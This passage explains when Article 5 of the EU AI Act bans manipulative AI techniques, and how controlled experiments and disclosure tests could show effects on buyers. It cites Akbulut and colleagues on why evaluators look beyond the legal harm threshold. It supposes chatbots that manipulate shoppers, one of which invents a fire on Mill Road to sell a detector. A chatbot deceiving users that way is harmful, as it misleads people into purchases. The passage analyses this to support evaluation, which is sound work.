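Under Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whether manipulation is banned depends on both the process and the outcome. One part bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if the technique also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Another part covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with a similar harm condition.

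A controlled experiment comparing the plain-scene message with the bare message would show whether the scene changed what people bought. The disclosure test would help show whether they had lacked information they needed. Neither would show that the loss was significant. Article 5 does not specify a sum, and an extra $2,160 could be serious for one family and minor for another. The article covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so small losses among many customers might count, but a regulator or court would have to decide.

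Besides process harm, Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons for evaluators to look beyond this legal threshold. A developer can observe a model's behaviour before release but usually not its consequences, and small individual harms can add up across society. The alarm chatbot could therefore fail a developer's test without breaking the law. So could a chatbot that invented the fire on Mill Road, even if its only effect was to persuade people to buy a $20 detector they needed.
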